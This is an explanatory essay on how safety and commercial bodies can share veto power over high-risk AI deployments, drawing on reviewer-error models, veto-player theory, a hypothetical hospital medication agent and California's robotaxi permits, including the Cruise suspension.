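# How separate bodies can share veto power over high-risk AI deployments without deadlock

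## What a divided veto is and where AI deployments meet one

Deploying an AI system means using it outside the laboratory, with real customers, patients or passengers. One organisation usually decides whether to deploy, most often the company that built the system. For some high-risk systems, however, two or more separate bodies can each block the deployment, on the same question or on different ones. This arrangement is called a *divided veto*. One of the bodies is commonly a *safety body*, which judges whether the system's risks are acceptable. Another is commonly a *commercial body*, which decides whether and on what terms the system is offered as a product or service. A company board is the obvious example of a commercial body, but a public regulator of paid services also fits the definition.

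Divided vetoes are much older than AI. An American scientist who has won a federal grant for a study on human volunteers still cannot begin until an institutional review board, a committee that protects research subjects, has approved the study. Neither the funder nor the board can overrule the other. But a decision can stall at any body that holds a veto, and the delay can hold up a system that would save lives as easily as one that would kill people.

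### What counts as a divided veto

Sometimes both bodies judge the same question. For example, two committees each decide whether a model is safe enough, and either can stop it. One committee then checks the other's work, and the two can contradict each other. In other cases the bodies judge different questions, with one assessing safety and the other fares or contracts. Both can then be right and the system still stays off, because safety and commercial merit don't always go together.

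If one body decides and another only advises, the veto is not divided, though it can look that way from outside. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, found only one company ethics board whose decisions were binding, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram and has no say over the release of AI models. They think it "very difficult, if not impossible" to make the decisions of a board inside the company legally binding. A contract can bind the company to an outside board's decisions, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring them is liability for breach.

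Advisers can put pressure on a company without holding a veto. When Axon, which makes tasers, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, nine of the board's eleven members resigned. The resignations embarrassed Axon but did not legally block the plan. A body is advising, not vetoing, if the company may lawfully go ahead after the body says no. Some arrangements fall in between. Schuett and his co-authors, for example, suggest a contract under which the company's directors could override the ethics board if they matched its voting majority.

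### Where they exist

A divided veto can exist inside a company, as it does at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit rather than the business, can halt the release of a model, according to Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service.

California divides the veto over robotaxis between two public regulators. A company that wants to charge for rides needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission and a deployment permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (CPUC, 2020).

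The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has a safeguard procedure that lets a national authority restrict a risky system and lets the European Commission rule on whether the restriction stands.

The United States may add a federal body to the list. Senate negotiators want Washington to have the power to block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has shown lawmakers its own draft bill. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg, in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, that it would let the government "block or deter" dangerous deployments. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the Department of Commerce would take its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the release.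 The department and the judge would therefore both have to agree to stop a release, whereas under a divided veto any one body can stop it.

### Why divide the decision at all

One reason is that people with the expertise to judge whether a model would help somebody make a weapon can rarely judge whether a hospital contract is sound. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single American project to build AI with general, human-level abilities, would give high-stakes decisions to a civilian-led board of technical experts. Its members would have to be able to assess a *safety case*, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are tolerable. The board could make reversible decisions by simple majority but would need a supermajority for irreversible ones.

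Another reason to divide a veto is distrust of a single decider who profits from release. Schuett and his co-authors point out that commercial pressure can tempt a company to cut corners on safety, and that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google spoke of "recalibrating" the risk it would accept. Insiders can share this distrust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote as he took up a safety oversight role there that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

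The remaining reason is legitimacy, meaning that those who bear the risk should have a say in it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 proposal for chips that would enforce internationally agreed rules on AI computing, contains the most extreme version. Under one version of the scheme, any approver could in effect shut down the whole industry. The proposal presents this first as a defect, then as a possible virtue, since AI development could continue only with the consent of all major stakeholders. Legitimacy also requires that people know who holds the veto and by what rules. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complains that nobody in the United States can say which agency judges whether AI companies have kept their safety commitments, or at what point a company has broken them.

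These reasons support different designs. Expertise is a reason to give each body its own question. Distrust is a reason to have someone independent recheck the question the company has already answered, and legitimacy is mostly a reason to include more parties in the decision.

### Stalling and formality

The commercial worry is that a shared veto will stall useful systems. In R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), Steven Greenhut calls the state notorious for slow and bureaucratic permitting, although he was responding to news of progress for robotaxis there.

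People on the safety side fear the opposite, that the second approval becomes a formality. Critics call an ethics process that exists mainly for public relations "ethics washing". A veto can also weaken because the same people serve on both bodies. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, raised this concern about the company's nonprofit and business boards, which at the time had the same members except for one.

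Both worries seem reasonable, but the obvious fix for each makes the other worse. If the safety body has a short deadline and its silence counts as approval, nothing stalls, but a company can simply wait for the deadline to pass. Making the body's refusal final, with no time limit, keeps anyone from mistaking it for a formality, but it also lets one stubborn or understaffed committee hold back a good system for years.

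### A hospital example, and the vocabulary

In a hypothetical case, a company has built an AI agent that orders medication in hospitals. It reads the patient's chart, chooses a drug and a dose, and sends the order to the pharmacy. Safety body S judges whether the risks are acceptable. Commercial body C decides whether and on what terms the company sells the agent. Both bodies must approve before the agent is released.

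"Release" sounds like one decision, but in this case it is at least five:

- *The risk threshold.* How many harmful orders in a hundred thousand are tolerable, and how does anyone measure them?
- *Price and customers.* What does the agent cost, and which hospital groups may buy it?
- *Places of use.* Does it work on every ward, or only where a pharmacist checks each order?
- *Updates.* Does a new version of the underlying model need a new approval, or does the old one carry over?
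- *Withdrawal.* Who can switch the agent off, and who can switch it on again?

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) makes a formal proposal for a narrow permission of this kind, a certificate that would cover a single deployment, such as one system in one hospital for one clinical function. The certificate would carry conditions and an expiry date, and it could be revoked. The system would get a score from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions (risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability), and in high-risk settings every score would have to clear its own threshold. An excellent score on control could not make up for a poor one on auditability, so any one criterion could block a deployment, as any one institution can under a divided veto.

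Suppose S finds that the agent misjudges doses for children. S refuses approval and gives its reasons, and the rules make its answer final. This is a refusal, and it settles the matter even if C objects. Suppose instead that S will approve the agent only if it is kept off children's wards, C will sell it only to whole hospitals, and no rule determines whose view prevails or what happens in the meantime. This is a *deadlock*, meaning that the bodies cannot agree and no rule produces a decision. The distinction matters because people who dislike a refusal tend to call it a deadlock and ask for a way around it.

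The remaining terms name the rules that keep a disagreement from ending there, and the kinds of refusal they work on.

| Term | Meaning | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved competence | A question that one body alone may decide, so that the other bodies must accept its answer | S alone sets the tolerable rate of harmful orders |
| Absolute veto | A refusal that no other body can override and that does not expire | S's no on children's wards stands until S changes its mind |
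| Suspensive veto | A refusal that holds a decision up for a time, or until another body reviews it, and that can then lapse or give way to an override | S's no holds for 60 days, after which a review panel may lift it |
| Default outcome | What happens if the bodies reach no decision: the system stays off, stays as it is, or goes ahead | The new version does not load and the old one keeps running |
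| Deemed consent | A rule that treats silence, or a refusal without reasons, as agreement once a deadline has passed | S does not answer within 30 days about a new hospital, so C may sell there |
| Tie-breaking procedure | A rule that produces a decision when the bodies disagree, such as a casting vote, a vote by a wider group or a ruling by a higher authority | The health ministry rules on the children's wards |
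| Escalation | Passing a disagreement to successively higher levels, usually within fixed times | The dispute goes from the project leads to the heads of S and C, then to the ministry |

Schuett and his co-authors warn that a board which needs too large a majority, or too many members present, may be unable to adopt certain decisions, and that this could bias it towards inaction. The effect of inaction on the hospital agent depends on the default. If the agent needs S's approval, it stays off the wards when S cannot reach a decision, but if it may run unless S vetoes it, it can go ahead.

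### The veto as a missing piece of AI governance

The broadest recent argument for giving somebody a binding no comes from Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*. They call institutional veto power a "missing governance primitive", by which they mean a basic building block that other dangerous fields have and AI lacks. Their precedents are nuclear inspections, research ethics boards and export licences. Their target is narrower than the title suggests: they want to stop military and abusive uses of AI research, and the veto would fall on transfer and deployment, leaving inquiry and publication free. (One of their sample grant conditions nevertheless requires committee review before publication.)

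The paper argues that ethics reviews without a veto fail because responsibility is spread so widely that nobody has to act, because an institution that holds back loses money to one that doesn't, and because paperwork takes the place of changing the decision. In its toy model, *n* actors form a chain, each coordinating with probability α, and the enforceable share of responsibility is α^(n−1)/n. This share is about 13% at the paper's default values of six actors and α = 0.95, and 100% with a binding veto.

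However, that 1 reflects an assumption that the veto works perfectly, so the model cannot be evidence that vetoes work. The model also describes a chain in which people must coordinate to stop something, so extra actors weaken it. Under a divided veto, any one body can stop the deployment alone, so an extra body makes stopping it easier.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a veto would not redistribute research funding or dismantle the defence industry, and that hostile actors could capture it. They want researchers to document real veto decisions and follow their effects over time. They expect a review to take 30 to 60 days, which they consider modest for research that runs for years, but it would be a long delay for a company that releases a new model every few months.

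In the sample rules, the result of a split vote depends on details that the general argument doesn't cover. One sample charter requires five votes out of eight for a veto. A separate rule, for accepting defence grants, gives the committee 30 days and treats a failure to decide as permission. Under both rules together, a committee split four to four would let the grant through. For deployment contracts, the committee also has 30 days to approve, modify or refuse, but no default is given, so if the committee splits, it is unclear whether the system may run.

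## What a second veto does to mistakes, delay and the chance of agreement

Even when every body decides promptly, a second veto changes which systems go ahead, because reviewers mistakenly reject some systems that are fine and approve some that aren't. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) worked out in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* how such mistakes add up under different arrangements of reviewers. They were thinking of whole economies and large firms, but their model applies to any group of people who accept or reject proposals.

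"The Architecture of Economic Systems: Hierarchies and Polyarchies" compares a *hierarchy*, in which a project needs one reviewer's approval and then another's, with a *polyarchy*, in which any one reviewer's approval is enough. A market works roughly like a polyarchy, since an inventor whom one firm turns away can try another. A divided veto is a hierarchy in this sense, even if neither body outranks the other. If reviewers are equally strict under both arrangements, the hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than the polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

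### Two reviewers, with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer passes 90% of sound systems and 20% of unsound ones, and that their mistakes are independent, meaning an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely. If both must approve, 81% of sound systems get through (0.9 × 0.9), as do 4% of unsound ones (0.2 × 0.2). If either approval is enough, a system fails only when both reviewers reject it, so 99% of sound systems and 36% of unsound ones get through. The last column of the table shows the results of each rule for 1,000 proposals, 900 sound and 100 unsound.

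| Approvals needed | Sound systems approved | Unsound systems approved | Approved out of 900 sound and 100 unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer only | 90% | 20% | 810 and 20 |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% | 729 and 4 |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% | 891 and 36 |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 10.4% | 875 and 10 |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.8% | 656 and 1 |

The general formula appears in Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. If *n* reviewers each approve a proposal independently with probability *p*, and it needs at least *k* approvals, it passes with probability

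h(k, n, p) = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j), summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways of choosing *j* reviewers out of *n*. Each term is the chance that exactly *j* of them approve. For two approvals out of three and a sound system, the sum is 3 × 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.729 = 0.972. Putting in 0.2 for an unsound system gives 0.104.

Requiring approval from two of three reviewers leads to fewer wrong approvals and fewer wrong refusals than relying on a single reviewer. Neither rule for two reviewers reduces both kinds of mistake. However, the two-of-three rule isn't a divided veto, because no single body can block a system.

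### When the second veto pays

In the example, adding a second reviewer stops 16 more unsound systems but also blocks 81 more sound ones. The second veto is therefore worth adding only if each unsound deployment does more than about five times (81/16) as much harm as a sound one does good. If a sound version of the hospital agent would prevent ten deaths a year, an unsound one would have to cause more than about fifty a year to justify the second veto.

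In general, let *a* be the share of proposals that are sound, *p* and *q* the rates at which one reviewer passes sound and unsound systems, *G* the gain from a sound deployment and *L* the loss from an unsound one. A second veto pays if

L/G > a · p(1 − p) / [(1 − a) · q(1 − q)].

With the numbers above, that is (0.9 × 0.09) / (0.1 × 0.16), or 5.06.

Sah and Stiglitz explain why by supposing that two reviewers assess every project. The choice between "both must approve" and "either may approve" then matters only when the reviewers disagree. In the example, they disagree on 162 sound systems and 32 unsound ones. Blocking all of these makes sense only if an unsound system does more than 162/32 times as much harm as a sound one does good, which is the same figure of about five.

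Whether a second veto is worthwhile depends heavily on the quality of the proposals. If only half are sound, the break-even ratio falls to about 0.56, so a second veto can be worthwhile even when an unsound system does less harm than a sound one does good. If 99% are sound, the ratio is about 56. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that committees should require more approvals when the pool of proposals is worse. So a company with excellent internal testing has a fair argument against another outside veto, if outsiders can verify the quality of that testing.

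Each further veto is harder to justify. If 90% of proposals are sound, a third body with a veto is worth adding only if the harm ratio exceeds about 23, and a fourth only if it exceeds about 100. Below about 23, a majority vote of three also does better than two vetoes, ignoring the cost of the extra reviewer, and above it the two vetoes do better. For a system that might help somebody make a weapon, the harm could easily be thousands of times the benefit, which would justify even a fourth veto. For a scheduling assistant, the ratio probably isn't that high, and one competent reviewer is enough.

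The calculations make two assumptions that matter for AI. One is that a rejected project never returns. In practice, a company fixes its system, or just its paperwork, and applies again. This makes a wrongful rejection less harmful: if a sound system loses only a fifth of its value before it is approved, the break-even ratio drops from five to about one. But unsound systems can reapply too. If the bodies assess each application afresh, an unsound system with a 4% chance of approval per attempt has about an 11.5% chance of getting through in three attempts.

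The other assumption is that both reviewers judge soundness, which a commercial body usually doesn't. Suppose S, the safety body, reviews the 1,000 proposals alone and passes 810 sound systems and 20 unsound ones. C, the commercial body, then approves 70% of these on grounds unrelated to safety, leaving 567 sound systems and 14 unsound ones. Fewer unsound systems are in use only because fewer systems are in use overall. The unsound share of deployed systems is 2.4% with or without C, whereas a second competent safety reviewer would cut it to about 0.5%. Sah and Stiglitz note that organisations often review projects first on technical grounds, then on financial grounds, and then on strategic and political grounds. Each stage may be useful, but the number of approvals a system has received overstates how carefully anyone has checked its safety.

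### Delay

The delay a second review adds depends on whether the two reviews run one after the other or at the same time. If S needs 60 days and C needs 30, they take 90 days in sequence and 60 days if run simultaneously. Sah and Stiglitz point out that simultaneous review takes the least time, while a chain in which every reviewer must approve takes the most.

Reviewing in a chain saves work because later reviewers never see the proposals that earlier ones rejected. In the example, the first reviewer rejects 17% of proposals, so a chain of two saves 17 reviews for every hundred proposals but delays the other 83. If most proposals were bad, a chain would save far more. So when most applicants are competent, two bodies should generally start work on the same day, unless one needs the other's findings.

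Delay also raises the harm ratio needed to justify a second body. If waiting for that body takes away a tenth of the value of every sound system that gets approved, the break-even ratio rises from about five to nearly ten. Starting both reviews together shortens the wait but doesn't remove it, because the release still depends on the slower body. If each body independently has an 80% chance of finishing within two months, the chance that both do is 64%. A body that can make the other wait also gains bargaining power.

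### Reviewers who share evidence, and reviewers who relax

Sah and Stiglitz argue in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) that fallible people could in principle reach perfect decisions if enough of them reviewed each project independently and in the right arrangement, provided their judgments were better than chance. Only the cost prevents this. Sah (1991) compares the result to an engineering theorem about building reliable systems from unreliable components, which requires an infinite number of components and so, to an economist, an infinite budget.

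For AI systems, a lack of independence is likely to limit the value of a second veto well before a lack of money does. S and C may both rely on the company's own test results because nobody else has run the tests. If C always reaches the same verdict as S, the pair approves 90% of sound systems and 20% of unsound ones, just as S would alone, so the second veto adds cost and delay without correcting any mistakes.

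The result can be worse if both bodies miss the same faults. Suppose the company never tested the hospital agent on children's charts. Neither body can then see the fault, and whenever one approves an unsound agent, the other does too. Their objections to sound agents can still be independent, since each body can find its own reasons for doubt. The pair then approves 81% of sound systems and still 20% of unsound ones. The second veto blocks 81 sound systems in the thousand without stopping any unsound ones. A second safety reviewer is therefore much more useful if it has its own evidence, such as tests it designed and ran itself, than if it has only its own vote.

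Reviewers also change their behaviour when they know that someone else is checking. Scott Sagan made this argument about nuclear facilities, where officials were rushing to add guards after the attacks of September 11, 2001. His paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* argues that extra guards could make a site less secure, for three reasons. A failure can spread through the whole force, as when one guard is working for the attackers. Guards may shirk because they count on their colleagues, and people who feel better protected may take bigger risks.

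The size of the effect is uncertain. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's model of shirking, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With six guards, every guard's effectiveness is zero. Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, replaced the subtraction with multiplication, so that each addition leaves every guard 85% as effective as before. Total effectiveness then rises well above the peak in Sagan's model and later declines, but never collapses. If each addition makes every guard only 5% less effective, the force soon becomes almost fully effective and stays that way. Bunn found no public data showing which curve is right. He read Sagan's paper as a warning rather than a case against more guards, and he pointed out that a guard who expects to win is more likely to stay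 and fight. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated all three of Sagan's explanations and found support for two. A simulation can test whether an explanation is internally consistent, but it can't show how much real guards shirk.

A modest drop in care by both reviewers can cancel the benefit of the second. If each passes 45% of unsound systems instead of 20%, the pair passes about 20%, the same as one careful reviewer. The benefit can also disappear if the company's developers test less because two committees will review the result. If the sound share of proposals falls from 90% to 50%, two careful reviewers approve 20 unsound systems per thousand proposals, as many as one reviewer did before, and only half as many sound ones.

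Some leniency is sensible, however. Sah and Stiglitz find that when reviewers can choose how strict to be, each reviewer in a hierarchy should set a lower bar than each reviewer in a polyarchy, because the junior reviewer's approvals will be checked again and the senior reviewer sees only projects that have already passed once. Suppose that, with a lower bar, each reviewer passes 95% of sound systems and 35% of unsound ones. Together they pass about 90% and 12%, which is better than a single strict reviewer who passes 90% and 20%. So a safety body that becomes a little more lenient after a second body arrives may be doing its job well. The danger is that it will read files less carefully and get worse at telling sound systems from unsound ones.

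Letting reviewers choose their own standards can reverse the earlier conclusion about poor proposals. In one example that Sah and Stiglitz solve in full, a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, and approval by any one reviewer does better than approval by all when fewer than half of the projects are good. Reviewers set stricter standards when most projects are bad, which makes a second chance for rejected projects valuable. The break-even figures above hold only if the reviewers' pass rates stay fixed.

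### When the bodies want different things

All of this assumes that the reviewers want the same outcome and disagree only about the facts, but S and C want different outcomes. C may fully accept S's estimate of the risk and still want to sell the agent more widely than S does, in which case more evidence won't settle their disagreement.

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist Tsebelis (1995) defines a *veto player* as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The United States has three in ordinary lawmaking: the House, the Senate and the President. The status quo persists unless there is some change that every veto player prefers to it. Policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows, as their aims move further apart, and as each group becomes more united internally. A committee with shifting majorities will accept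 a wider range of proposals than one whose members all think alike.

For example, the hospital agent's possible releases could range from 0 (no release) to 10 (unrestricted sale to every hospital for every ward). S's ideal is 3, perhaps adult wards only with a pharmacist checking each order, and C's is 9. Between any two options, each body prefers the one closer to its ideal, and any change needs both to agree.

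If the agent is not yet on the market, the status quo is 0. S's ideal is three steps from both 0 and 6, so S will accept any release between them. C will accept any release above 0, so any release between 0 and 6 suits both. If the agent is already on limited release, at 5, no change suits both, because S would agree only to a tighter release and C only to a wider one.

| Current release | S would accept | C would accept | Both would accept |
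|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0, below 6 | Anything above 0 | Above 0, below 6 |
| 2 | Above 2, below 4 | Anything above 2 | Above 2, below 4 |
| 5 | Above 1, below 5 | Anything above 5 | Nothing |
| 8 | Anything below 8 | Above 8, below 10 | Nothing |
| 10 | Anything below 10 | Above 8, below 10 | Above 8, below 10 |

The bodies and their aims are the same in every row, so whether they can agree depends on where they start. They can't agree to change any release between 3 and 9. A small pilot also lowers the release C can hope for. With no release yet, C can hope for almost 6, because S would rather have a fairly wide release than none. Once a pilot has put the agent at 2, S has most of what it wants and will accept nothing higher than 4.

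The result also depends on who makes the offer. If the status quo is 0 and C can make S a take-it-or-leave-it offer, C should propose something just under 6. If S makes the offer, it can propose exactly 3, and C will accept because it prefers 3 to 0. Rules on divided vetoes tend to spell out who may refuse, but here the choice of who drafts the proposal moves the result by almost three steps out of ten.

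In this theory, adding a veto doesn't always make agreement harder. A privacy regulator that would like the release set at 6 prefers any change that both S and C prefer, so its veto makes no difference. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such a player "absorbed". A regulator that wants 1 does make agreement harder, because starting from 0 it will accept nothing above 2. On a single scale like this one, only the two bodies with the most extreme positions affect the outcome. In the model of fallible reviewers, by contrast, a third veto always blocks more systems, even if the third body wants the same things as the others, because it makes its own mistakes. A real third body with moderate views would probably cause few disputes over aims but still turn down some good systems by mistake.

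### Systems already in use

In the row for 8, suppose S once thought a wide release was fine, but then learned that the agent misjudges doses for children and now wants 3. If every change needs both approvals, the same rule that protects patients from a hasty release also lets C block a recall and keep the agent at 8.

Tsebelis considers stability good if you like the status quo and bad if you don't. So the right to stop a release is worth much less to a safety body if withdrawing a system takes a joint decision. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, for example, either the Department of Commerce or the judge could leave a dangerous system on sale. By contrast, an approval that expires, like the certificate Saparning proposes, returns the status quo to 0 on the day it lapses, and C has to accept something below 6 or have nothing to sell.

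People also look for ways around a veto. When President Mitterrand of France refused to sign government ordinances, the right-wing majority passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary bills, which he had no power to veto. An AI company might avoid a veto by calling a release a research preview or an update to an existing product, if the rules for those are less strict.

### Bargaining, learning and the evidence

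The release scale leaves out the bargaining that real bodies can do over things other than how wide the release is. For example, S might accept a move from 5 to 6 if C pays for a pharmacist to check every order, because the wider release with the checks is safer than the narrower one without them.

The two bodies can also trade across cases. Suppose two agents are both stuck at 5, and S cares three times as much about the first as about the second, while C cares three times as much about the second. Moving the first to 3 and the second to 7 leaves both bodies better off, although each would reject one of the moves on its own. Legislatures get a lot done this way. Such trades are more awkward for a safety body, because it would be approving the second agent in exchange for a concession on the first, and its approval would be little evidence that the second is safe.

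In the model, each body's aims are fixed, which is reasonable for political parties over one parliament but less so for a committee that receives new safety data every week. If six months of clean records from the limited release persuade S that 6 would be acceptable, then from a starting point of 5 both bodies will accept anything above 5 and below 7. An apparent clash of aims may be a disagreement about risk that data can settle, so it makes sense to collect the data before asking a higher authority to rule.

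Tsebelis says the theory agrees with existing empirical studies, including his own work on labour legislation in Europe. His most striking example is the European Union, where an informal agreement let any national government block a measure in the Council of Ministers until the Single European Act of 1987. The Act brought in qualified majority voting, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. That fits the theory's prediction, but the governments presumably gave up their vetoes because they already wanted a single market, so it's hard to tell how much of the change came from the voting rule. Tsebelis also uses the theory to explain why President Clinton's ambitious health plan failed while smaller changes later passed.

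Other political scientists have been more cautious. Ganghof (2003) treats the theory as the main theoretical rival to Arend Lijphart's well-known classification of democracies, but the paper's title, *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, suggests reservations. The title of a 2010 chapter by Thomas König and Dirk Junge, *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, raises a fair question about the theory, which predicts that veto players will block whatever they dislike.

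Nobody can observe a body's ideal point directly, and a researcher who infers it from the body's votes can't then use the same votes to test the theory. The evidence also comes from parliaments and governments, so it is only an indirect guide to how a safety committee and a company board would behave. I would trust the table above to show which starting points are likely to cause trouble, but not to predict where a particular pair of bodies will end up.

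## Reserved competences: giving each body its own question

The hospital agent got stuck at a release of 5 because S, the safety body, and C, the commercial body, had to agree on how widely the company sells it. One way to avoid this is to give each body its own *reserved competences*, so that the two no longer decide the same question.

### How the rule works

Whoever drafts the rules first lists the decisions a release involves, then assigns each to one body, whose answer binds the others. The bodies will sometimes disagree about which of them should decide a question, so the rules also need to name someone to settle these disputes. For the hospital agent, the list might look like this.

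| Decision | Who decides | What follows for the other body |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | S | C cannot sell an agent that exceeds it |
| Price and customers | C | S cannot refuse because it dislikes the price |
| Places of use | S sets the widest list of wards and C chooses from it | C can sell for fewer wards but not for more |
| Updates | S decides which new versions need fresh approval, and C decides when to ship approved ones | C cannot relabel a new version to avoid a review |
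| Withdrawal | S for safety reasons, C for any reason | Neither can keep the agent running after the other withdraws it |

Switching the agent back on is a separate decision, which the rules may leave to both bodies together.

With this list, the two bodies can no longer contradict each other on the same question. If S sets the limit at five harmful orders per hundred thousand, C can't set it at ten. Each body can still block the whole release, S by finding that the agent exceeds the limit and C by declining to sell it. Either decision keeps the agent off the wards, but as a refusal rather than a deadlock.

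The rule also makes it possible to change the releases that were stuck on the ten-step scale. Suppose S alone sets the widest permitted release and C may choose anything up to that limit. S's ideal is 3 and C's is 9, so S sets the limit at 3 and C releases at 3, wherever the agent starts. If S learns that an agent already at 8 misjudges doses for children, S can lower the release to 3 without asking C.

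This rigidity can block a release that both bodies would prefer to none. If C can't cover its expenses on any release below 4, S's limit of 3 results in no release, even though both bodies would prefer 4. The wording of the reserved question also matters. S would answer 3 if asked which release is best, but almost 6 if asked for the widest release it would accept rather than have none. S should therefore hear from C before answering, even though C has no vote.

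A reserved competence also removes the second check. If C must accept S's judgment on safety, nobody catches S's mistakes, so the rule offers little to anyone who distrusts S.

### Two permits for a robotaxi

California has divided the robotaxi decision this way for years. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the vehicle on the road, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses the passenger service. The legislature directed the DMV to adopt whatever requirements it finds necessary for autonomous vehicles to operate safely on public roads, according to *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed ruling by a CPUC commissioner. A company that has the DMV's permit and wants to carry passengers must then apply to the CPUC. In an earlier proposed decision, CPUC (2018) described its own rules as protecting passengers and the DMV's as covering the safe operation of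 the vehicles.

The two permits can allow different levels of operation without contradicting each other. In April 2026 the DMV allowed Nuro, which makes self-driving technology, to test its robotaxis on public roads without a driver. In May the CPUC allowed it to carry passengers, but only with a safety monitor on board, according to Kothari's *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied*. So Nuro could run its cars empty, or with passengers and a monitor, but it couldn't yet charge fares.

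Because the DMV goes first, the two reviews run mostly in sequence. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, got the DMV's approval to serve a much bigger area on November 21, 2025. According to the disposition letter from CPUC (2026), Waymo applied to the CPUC on January 28, filed a supplement on May 15 and received approval on August 14. The CPUC's approval came 266 days after the DMV's, though Waymo took the first 68 of those days to apply. Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026) adds that the CPUC suspended the request at one point and that Waymo had asked for approval of a safety plan for the new area. The CPUC needs to know which area the DMV has approved before it can finish, but it could presumably start reading a passenger safety plan earlier.

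The two agencies' jobs overlap more than their descriptions suggest. When opponents challenged Waymo's CPUC permit in court, the judges upheld the CPUC's finding that Waymo had a "good safety record". According to the law firm Perkins Coie, they relied on statistics showing that its driverless cars had been in few incidents, most of them fairly minor. They also accepted that isolated traffic violations did not bar a permit, since the CPUC refuses or revokes one only for "repeated or egregious violations". The CPUC was thus judging the same driving that the DMV had already licensed. It agreed with the DMV, but it could have disagreed on the same evidence, which a list of reserved competences is supposed to prevent.

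### Cruise

In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to reject Waymo's request to offer commercial rides throughout the city. It cited emergency calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic for minutes or hours, according to the California State Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

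Neither agency was well placed to handle the complaint. The CPUC protects passengers, and a stalled car that blocks a fire engine may be safe for its passenger. The DMV was responsible for road safety but lacked the facts to judge it. SFMTA's *Summary of Regulatory Authority Over Automated Driving in California* (2023), a fact sheet from San Francisco's transport agency, pointed out that companies with a commercial deployment permit did not have to send the DMV crash reports. The DMV learned of stalled cars from social media and the news. The CPUC collected quarterly data on the service but had set no required level of performance, and Cruise and Waymo had asked it to keep most of the data confidential. Giving a body sole charge of a question doesn't help much if that body doesn't receive the evidence it needs to answer it.

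On August 10, 2023, the CPUC approved the services of both Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise could now sell rides around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal power was to suspend or revoke the whole permit. It thought this too drastic and instead got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet.

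On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver (the Assembly's paper also uses "revoked"), after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began. Under the CPUC's rules, a company's authority to carry passengers lapses automatically when the DMV suspends or revokes its permit. Cruise therefore lost its right to sell driverless rides less than eleven weeks after the CPUC had granted it, with no vote at the CPUC.

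The automatic suspension made little practical difference on the day, because the cars could no longer lawfully drive, with or without passengers. It matters when the company tries to resume service, because it then has to recover two permits instead of one.

### Who gives the permit back

The CPUC's rules conflict on how the company recovers the second permit. The 2018 decision, which set up pilot programmes, requires the CPUC to determine that the company can safely resume service once the DMV has restored its own permit. The 2020 decision, which covers commercial deployment, keeps the CPUC authority suspended until the DMV restores its permit, but leaves open whether the authority then revives automatically, needs staff approval or needs a vote of the commissioners. Cruise's case did not settle the question, because Cruise did not regain its driverless permit and General Motors stopped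 funding the robotaxi service.

When the CPUC asked for comments, the replies followed the parties' interests fairly closely. Waymo wanted staff to be able to restore any permit. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wanted automatic restoration when the suspension had nothing to do with passenger safety, and a decision by the commissioners when the problem was systemic. San Francisco's transport agency and its airport would have let staff restore only the pilot permits for cars with a safety driver, and only after suspensions that involved neither safety nor deception. Local branches of the service workers' union SEIU wanted state and local agencies to give their approval as well, which would have added vetoes before a permit could be restored.

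Baker proposed a middle course on September 4, 2026. Once the DMV had restored the company's permit, the company would send CPUC staff proof of this and enough information to show that the problem behind the suspension was solved. Staff could then restore the passenger authority if the company met the CPUC's requirements. They could refer a case to the commissioners if it raised a new policy or legal issue or an unresolved factual dispute. If the repairs materially changed the company's passenger safety plan, the company would have to file a new one for review. The proposal has no legal effect unless the commissioners adopt it, and they could not take it up before October 8.

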